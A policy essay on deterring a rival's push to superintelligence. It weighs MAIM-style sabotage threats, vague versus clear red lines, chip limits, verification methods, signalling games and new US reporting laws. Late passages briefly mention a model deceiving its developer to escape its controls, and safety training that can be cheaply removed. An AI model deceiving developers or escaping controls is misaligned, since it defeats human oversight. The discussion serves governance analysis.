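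So small steps make a response hard to justify, though not irrational. B would have to explain to A, to its allies and to its own public why it had accepted six similar steps but not the seventh. It would also have to trust its estimate of the total, which could easily be wrong by more than one step. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if its rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. By moving in small steps, A makes such an explosion less evident.

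Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist whose work on deterrence MIRI drew on, argues that B has less to fear because progress will be gradual. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute power. He is probably right about AI as a whole, but the nuclear balance could still change quickly, for the reasons given earlier.

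### Can an unclear threat deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has blacked out the American power grid. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what a pilot must do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Even MIRI uses America's deliberately ambiguous policy towards Taiwan to illustrate how deterrence works.

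An unclear line can even deter better than a clear one. Suppose A is again considering the ten steps. It gains 4 from each step that B tolerates and loses 30 if a step provokes B. If B announces that it will respond to the eighth step, A takes seven and stops. If A knows only that B's limit is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps, the first step has a 10% chance of provoking B, the second 11% and the third 12.5%. A step is worth taking only if that chance is below about 11.8%, so A stops after two.

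This result depends on A's belief that B has a limit. If A thinks there is an even chance that B is bluffing and will never respond, the risk of a response is only 5% at the first step and 9% at the tenth, so A takes all ten. Each step that B tolerates also makes a bluff look more likely, and after nine of them A would put the chance at 91%. Ambiguity therefore works badly for B when A can advance in small steps, because A takes B's silence as evidence that it can continue.

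Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that, if all other communication fails, B can use mild early sabotage to show A that it has gone too far. In the example, a mild response after the second step would convince A that B wasn't bluffing about having a limit, and A would stop. The argument is sound if a state willing to disrupt a few computers is also willing to do much more, but A may conclude only that B is willing to disrupt a few computers.

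Some evidence from simulated races to superintelligence suggests that early sabotage can become a routine setback in AI research instead of a warning. Abecassis took part in exercises in which players represented the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage, or even open strikes, halted AI development, though he acknowledges that he has seen only a few.

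Covert sabotage is also a poor way for B to show what it will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on A knowing who attacked it, because the risk of losing a project can deter A whoever is responsible. They are right about that risk, but if A can't tell whether a training run failed because of sabotage or a software fault, it learns nothing about what B will tolerate. B has to choose between deniability, which protects it from retaliation, and a signal that A can understand.

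The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it first appears. A state that blacks out a country knows that it has done something hostile, even if it doesn't know how the victim will respond, but a company may see nothing hostile in training its next model. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare ambiguous threats to laws that require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it. People can live with such laws because courts have decided many earlier cases, but no court will tell A whether B agrees with it about what makes a data centre reasonable. The talks between governments that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could settle some of these questions, and they accept that a threat triggered by something as vague as "AGI" would fail.

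*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, instead states explicitly that members may take "Protective Actions", including limited military force as a last resort, against a state that tries to build superintelligence. The drafters think clarity strengthens deterrence and makes the provision harder to misuse, because the text can describe when such actions are acceptable and require them to stop once the threat is gone. A clear limit also reassures a state that stays within it. Under an ambiguous threat, a state might be attacked for work it believed was permitted, and it has less reason to hold back if it expects that.

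### When stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised an objection that applies wherever the line is. A loses its programme if it gives in to B's threat, and loses essentially as much if it carries on and B sabotages the programme, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Let *V* be the value to A of completing its project, *W* the value of what it can keep if it complies, and *q* the chance that sabotage destroys everything. A's expected value from carrying on is (1 − *q*)*V*, so the threat deters it only if:

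*q* > 1 − *W*/*V*

In the RAND objection, *W* is zero. A keeps nothing by backing down, so it should carry on unless sabotage is certain to succeed. But Hendrycks and Khoja want B to aim its threats at especially dangerous methods, such as automated research, so that A has a reason to switch to safer ones. If A can keep ordinary AI worth 40 and dominance is worth 100, B needs a 60% chance of destroying A's programme to deter it. Their reply succeeds here because A still has something of value if it switches.

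Drawing the line early gives B more time to respond, but it also leaves A with less to lose by crossing it. Under the formula, if B forbids so much that A's remaining AI is worth only 10, B's sabotage must work 90% of the time to deter A.

Sabotage that only causes delay deters less. If A's project would still be worth 30 after an attack, B needs an 86% chance of success, rather than 60%, to protect the late line. MIRI expects delay to be the usual result. A developer that notices interference can go back to an earlier copy of its model and switch off computers before an attack spreads. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. B could make up for weak sabotage by threatening to harm A in other ways, but it would then rely on punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

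A delay can still help B if it is longer than A's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat alone would slow A down, because A would have to spend money and effort protecting its project. They also think a state that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. That inference is risky because A might be protecting its models from thieves, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model to improve security.

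### Threatening a nuclear-armed rival

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger, visible attacks, known attackers and a retaliatory force that would survive and reach its targets. They find that most of these are missing or doubtful in the case of AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are standards for retaliation, whereas MAIM is a form of prevention.

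The reply removes two items from the list, since B doesn't need to survive a first strike by A's AI or prove who launched one. But it makes two others, a clear trigger and good visibility, more important for MAIM than they are for nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until missiles are in the air, or even until they have landed, whereas B has to act while A's project is unfinished and its purpose is still unclear.

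B must also convince A that B would attack a nuclear power's territory. Mazarr doesn't find this credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja can answer that B wouldn't have to hit them all, since the largest projects depend on a few sites. But A could spread its work across more sites once it took the threat seriously. And if A reached superintelligence before B attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

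An ambiguous threat can also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that ambiguous threats work. If it has kept rivals from attacking the power grid, it may also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States could deliberately exploit this ambiguity by promising massive retaliation and hiding the state of its AI projects. They call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits.

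The economist Thomas Schelling described a way to threaten a nuclear power without promising to start a war. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match on purpose, but each can behave in ways that make an accident more likely. If every act of sabotage had a 2% chance of leading to war, ten acts would carry an 18% risk of war, and A might back down to avoid the next one.

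Under Schelling's logic, B's threat is believable only because both states really are in more danger. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller feared this would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's laboratories almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr and, separately, Frelinger and Mueller have since proposed making AI systems harder to disrupt, whereas MAIM would deliberately leave them exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself. That is fair if states would sabotage each other anyway, but much less so if an official doctrine would lead cautious governments to do it more often.

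### How likely is it that the threat would work?

Delaney, who had criticised MAIM with Wildeford, later estimated how likely MAIM is to slow American AI development. He broke the argument into three premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
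| China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes, since raising each number by ten percentage points gives 39% and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but also says that the third affects the second, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. Multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence, as long as each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. If the 60% for the third premise was estimated on the assumption that China has chosen to attack, the answer is still 25%.

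If the 60% chance that the United States backs down is only a general estimate of American resolve, the overall probability should be higher than 25%. Suppose the United States is equally likely to be cautious, with a 90% chance of backing down, or defiant, with a 30% chance. China reads the mood correctly and attacks 80% of the time when the United States is cautious and 40% of the time when it is defiant. The chances of an attack and of backing down still average 60% each, but China attacks mostly when the United States will give way, so the overall probability rises to 29%. If China misread the mood, it could fall below 25%.

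The figures also leave out cases in which deterrence fully succeeds. If the United States never races because it expects sabotage, China has no reason to attack, so the second premise is false even though the threat worked. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not visibly, but the calculation includes only cases in which sabotage causes a delay.

Delaney's numbers also imply a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Some of these cases would end with American data centres moving underground, but others could end in war. A government deciding whether to adopt MAIM should care about that 17% at least as much as the 25% chance that the threat works as intended.

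### Would China make the threat?

China can deter the United States this way only if its leaders think American superintelligence would endanger them. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race towards it.

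Public Chinese writing on relations with the United States often emphasises dialogue. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, welcomes the agreement the two countries' leaders made in May 2026 to begin government talks on AI. The Chinese edition, 肖, 孙 and colleagues' *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), records 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. Its essays cover cooperation on AI safety, the two countries' different paths to AGI, and military competition. The two governments could use such talks to explain their limits to each other, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. However, a university centre's publications are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do if they felt threatened.

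*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for both countries. If both governments agreed, they would need threats mainly to reassure each other that neither was cheating. But American companies have continued to accelerate, which suggests that at least one government doesn't agree.

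MIRI asks why, if MAIM is already the default, nobody sees states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects beyond export controls. Successful covert sabotage might never become public, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it isn't happening. But a threat can't deter a state that doesn't know about it. China may have made no such threat because it isn't yet worried. If its leaders became alarmed only once American AI research was almost fully automated, they would have little time for mild warnings and might have to use a serious attack as their first clear signal.

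## What can states do if they cannot tell when the line is crossed?

State B can prepare for a rival's dominance without knowing when it will arrive. It could make its forces and economy harder to defeat, seek commitments that would still bind A later, or press for limits on something easier to observe than AI progress, such as the number of chips in one place. These options still require B to recognise some things, but unlike MAIM, they don't require it to recognise a dangerous project before A finishes it.

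| Proposal | What B has to recognise | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | New weapons and attacks | Spending on protection, and slower AI development | A's methods improve faster than B can counter them |
| Mutual restraint | Roughly how far behind it is | Giving up the option of a preventive attack | One side suddenly pulls ahead |
| Costly signals from A | Whether A is keeping its commitments | A loses some freedom of action | Dominance is worth more to A than any penalty |
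| Limits on chips | Whether A has exceeded the limit | Useful AI that nobody can build | Better methods need fewer chips |
| Marks on military AI | Whether A's weapons carry the marks | Letting inspectors see military systems | The dangerous AI is civilian |

### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

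A state could follow this strategy without agreeing on what AGI is or noticing when it arrives, but it would still have to notice new weapons. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review of the strategy, describes two proposed agencies, one to organise countermeasures and one to monitor foreign AI. The reviewer sees a contradiction because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but rely on them to spot dangerous uses of it. However, a new missile defence is easier to detect than progress towards AGI, because building and testing it leaves more evidence than a change in research methods does. The criticism is more convincing for cyberweapons, which may leave no evidence before an attack.

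How well the strategy works depends on how fast B can respond. Suppose B has three kinds of nuclear forces, and once a year A finds a new way to threaten each of them. If B needs three months to counter each threat, each kind of force is vulnerable a quarter of the time. If the timing is random, all three are vulnerable at once less than 2% of the time. If B needs nine months, the figure is 42%. A could do better by saving up its discoveries and using them together.

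The reviewer also doubts that the strategy would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller acknowledges that a state pays for most protection in advance, and that duplicate facilities and tighter security can slow its own AI work. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can target any remaining weak point. On the other hand, protecting a data centre gives its owner little new ability to attack anyone, though a rival could still misread the purpose, and under MAIM heavy fortification would itself look suspicious.

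Some of this spending would be useful even if no state ever came close to dominance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that frequent AI accidents could cancel out much of what countries gain from AI, so a country that manages them well might overtake one that adopted AI first. Suppose A gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents. If B starts a year later, gains the same 100 and loses only 20, its total gain matches A's four years after A started. However, this argument concerns long economic competition, and better accident management would not protect B's submarines.

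Resilience is least reliable in the case B fears most, in which A's AI improves itself so fast that B can never catch up with the resulting weapons. Resilience would then only delay B's defeat, unless simple precautions such as dispersing its forces were enough to prevent it.

### Promising not to attack

Under "Resilient Equilibrium", Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr thinks that peace in the Cold War came from each side's certainty that the other could retaliate, and that MAIM reverses this logic.

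B could start on all of this today, without identifying a particular moment of danger. But the plan works only if neither side falls too far behind, and a follower can't simply decide to keep up. Mazarr is writing for the United States, which expects to stay near the front, and a country with a tenth of the leader's chips would get less from the advice.

The plan also relies on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects, though he accepts that a single profound threshold could change the situation. Anthropic's acceleration since he wrote gives governments less time to adjust between steps, but it doesn't establish that such a threshold exists.

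A promise not to attack, like other agreements to hold back, would be weakest once A was extending its lead. Mazarr treats these promises as a basis for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

### How a leader might show restraint

B would have less reason to attack if it believed that A would leave it alone after becoming dominant. Patell and Guest use a simple game to study how A could convince B of this. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal that may require it to give something up. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A becomes dominant and decides whether to use its power against B.

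Suppose each side would lose 20 units in a war. If A exploited its dominance, B would lose 100, while A would gain 100 if it were aggressive and nothing if it were restrained. The model compares four kinds of signal, which differ in when A takes the loss from signalling.

| Kind of signal | When A pays | Example | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public vow, with A's reputation at stake | Restrains A if the penalty is at least as large as its gain |
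| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems obey rules | Cannot separate the two types |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | Cannot separate the two types |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Restrains A if the deposit is at least as large as its gain |

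Sunk costs fail because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early war. In the example, a restrained A would accept a cost of up to 20 to prevent B's attack, while an aggressive A would accept up to 120, because it would avoid a loss of 20 and later gain 100. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

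Tying hands and deposits work differently, by penalising A if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A has no reason to break the promise. Both types of government then make the same promise, so B learns nothing about A's intentions but can rely on the promise either way. In one exception in the model, an aggressive A is so afraid of losing its lead later that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. It would then refuse to make the promise if the penalty was at least 120, and its refusal would reveal its type.

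The main difficulty is making the penalty large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state that had become dominant. A deposit could also come to matter less. If AI made A's economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5% of its income today would be worth only 0.5% of its income then.

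Patell and Guest suggest that A could keep many of its AI chips in another country. A would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A broke its promise. This deposit might hold its value better than money because A would still need chips. If A were aggressive, it might try to retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so before the host could destroy them, while also attacking B.

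The penalty has to restrain A's future governments too. If an attack always works, the earlier rule implies that B should hold back only while there is at most a 20% chance that A's later leaders will exploit their dominance despite the penalty (the loss of 20 from attacking divided by the loss of 100 from being exploited). If each election had a 10% chance of bringing such leaders to power, the chance that at least one had done so would be 19% after two elections and 27% after three.

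The game is deliberately a hard case, since both sides know that A will become dominant. In practice B would be unsure, and a much weaker signal might be enough to reassure it. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will become dominant and an 80% chance that A would then exploit its dominance. The combined risk is 24%, above B's limit of 20%. A signal that lowered the chance of exploitation only to 60% would reduce the combined risk to 18%. B's difficulty in recognising when the line is crossed therefore makes B easier to reassure, provided that it doesn't assume the worst.

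Patell and Guest list some modest steps that the United States could take soon, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave. Congress could also demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over sooner and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI-designed weapons could alarm B by suggesting that such weapons were close.

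More speculatively, A could build weapons that can fire only after an attack. B would have to be sure that the restriction worked and that A had no large stock of ordinary weapons. A missile that switched itself off over B's territory would be easier to design, because it would only have to detect its location, not determine who had started the war.

### Drawing the line at chips

MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. B could then check whether A had more than, say, 100,000 chips at one site, instead of judging how capable A's AI was. Satellite images and electricity use can help with that check. A secret chip factory would also be hard to equip, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the world already has roughly 20 million advanced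 AI chips, so a limit on new production would still leave states with a lot of computing power.

These limits would also prevent useful work, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also help design medicines or run ordinary businesses. MIRI accepts that some benefits of advanced AI would come later, because it aims to forestall advanced AI rather than steer it.

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit less protective. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about 27 months, roughly the size of the smallest data centre that satellites find reliably. The same drop would take 17 months at the fast end of the range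 and nearly four years at the slow end.

To keep the danger constant, governments would have to halve the limit every eight months, which would bring it to an eighth of its original level after two years. A would have to keep switching off chips it had been allowed to use. A could also use half as many chips for twice as long, so governments would need to limit total computation as well, which satellites can't measure.

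The erosion might be slower under an agreement, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. The draft treaty that would allow "Protective Actions" also restricts research towards superintelligence. This restriction would help preserve the limit, but inspectors would again have to find out what researchers were doing inside laboratories. In Gan's model, a freeze on computing power would also preserve the time to respond.

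### What inspectors could check

Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identify two things B would have to verify about A's promises. The AI systems that B knows about must be unable or unwilling to help A threaten B, and A must have no AI systems that B doesn't know about. The second is especially hard to verify, because B would have to rule out secret data centres across a whole country.

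| Method | Readiness | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | In use | Large data centres | What the chips are doing |
| Outside evaluators inside a company | Tried with the company's consent | Roughly how fast its AI is improving | Projects at other companies |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now | Secret projects that staff know about | Projects with very few staff |
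| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Research | Whether known chips are training a large model | Chips that A has hidden |
| Restrictions built into chips | Research, perhaps several years away | That certain chips can't do forbidden work | Older chips |
| Tests proving that a model lacks an ability | Early research | That a particular model is safe | Later changes to the model |

The methods ready for use can detect large projects but reveal little about their purpose. Most of the methods that might reveal it need more research, and A would have to cooperate with them. Even a good inspection could soon be out of date, because someone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

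In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that better technology alone would not solve this problem. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors can't tell its civilian uses from its military ones without learning a state's secrets. Inspecting a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

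They instead propose that the leading states and companies form a "cartel" that would make military AI recognisable. Military systems might carry a digital watermark, use different chips or run on separate networks, and countries that wanted to buy them would have to follow the same rules. Their precedent is the long-range missile. In the 1960s, American and Soviet missiles had similar launch arrangements to space rockets. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while space rockets still launched from above ground, so observers could tell them apart. But each side had its own reason to build silos, because they protected its missiles, and a watermark has no such military benefit.

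The marks would help B see which of A's weapons used AI, but not how good that AI was. They also would not reveal automated AI research, which would probably take place in a company's ordinary data centres. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if no state could keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from it, and if reaching AGI first didn't let a state eliminate its rivals. The cartel might therefore reduce suspicion during ordinary competition, but it would probably fail if dominance were close. Vaynman and Volpe also expected commercial pressure to keep breakthroughs fairly visible, which looks less likely after two companies withheld their codebreaking methods.

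### What governments and companies now report

As of late 2026, American law requires AI companies to disclose some of what B would want to know, but much of it only to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

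B can read the published plans to learn which dangers a company tests for and what it intends to do about them. It can't read the incident reports, which California exempts from its public records law, although the state will publish anonymised summaries each year. The reports cover events such as a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, or injuring someone after its developer loses control of it. They don't cover faster AI research, so A could move from a lead to dominance without anyone having to file one. Developers must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials could learn about a model's risks from these before its release, but they are confidential too.

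Companies' own thresholds are more relevant to the crossing but hard to compare. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its most serious level at fully automated AI research, one sign of which would be progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold while still far below OpenAI's. Each company also judges for itself whether it has reached its threshold, and B sees only what the company chooses to publish or what the law requires it to disclose.

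California can fine a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which gives B a little more reason to believe what companies publish. In Patell and Guest's terms, the fine ties the company's hands. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law defines a large developer as one with over $500 million in annual revenue. The fine would do little to deter a company that expected to gain much more by lying.

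The US federal government tests some models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* refers to classified benchmarking under Executive Order 14409, and criticises the order for setting no criteria for "trusted partners". These tests could give American officials early warning of a dangerous ability, but a foreign government would know only that the tests existed, not the results.

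On 4 October, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it has 120 days to examine standards for advanced models and the risks of AI, including threats to infrastructure and biosecurity. Its charter also proposes considering whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force will also review the existing ways of reporting such incidents.

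A reporting duty of this kind would help Washington learn that someone had stolen a model, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a company had automated its research. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and its deadline is in early 2027. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), but he named no foreign governments.

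B could learn more from what the task force's leader, Clayton, says in public. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which a rival could take as a sign that Washington intends to keep racing. Official vocabulary has become less informative because, five days before announcing the task force, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in much of their official writing. A foreign analyst who searches American documents for signs of superintelligence will now find the term in routine notices about ordinary software.
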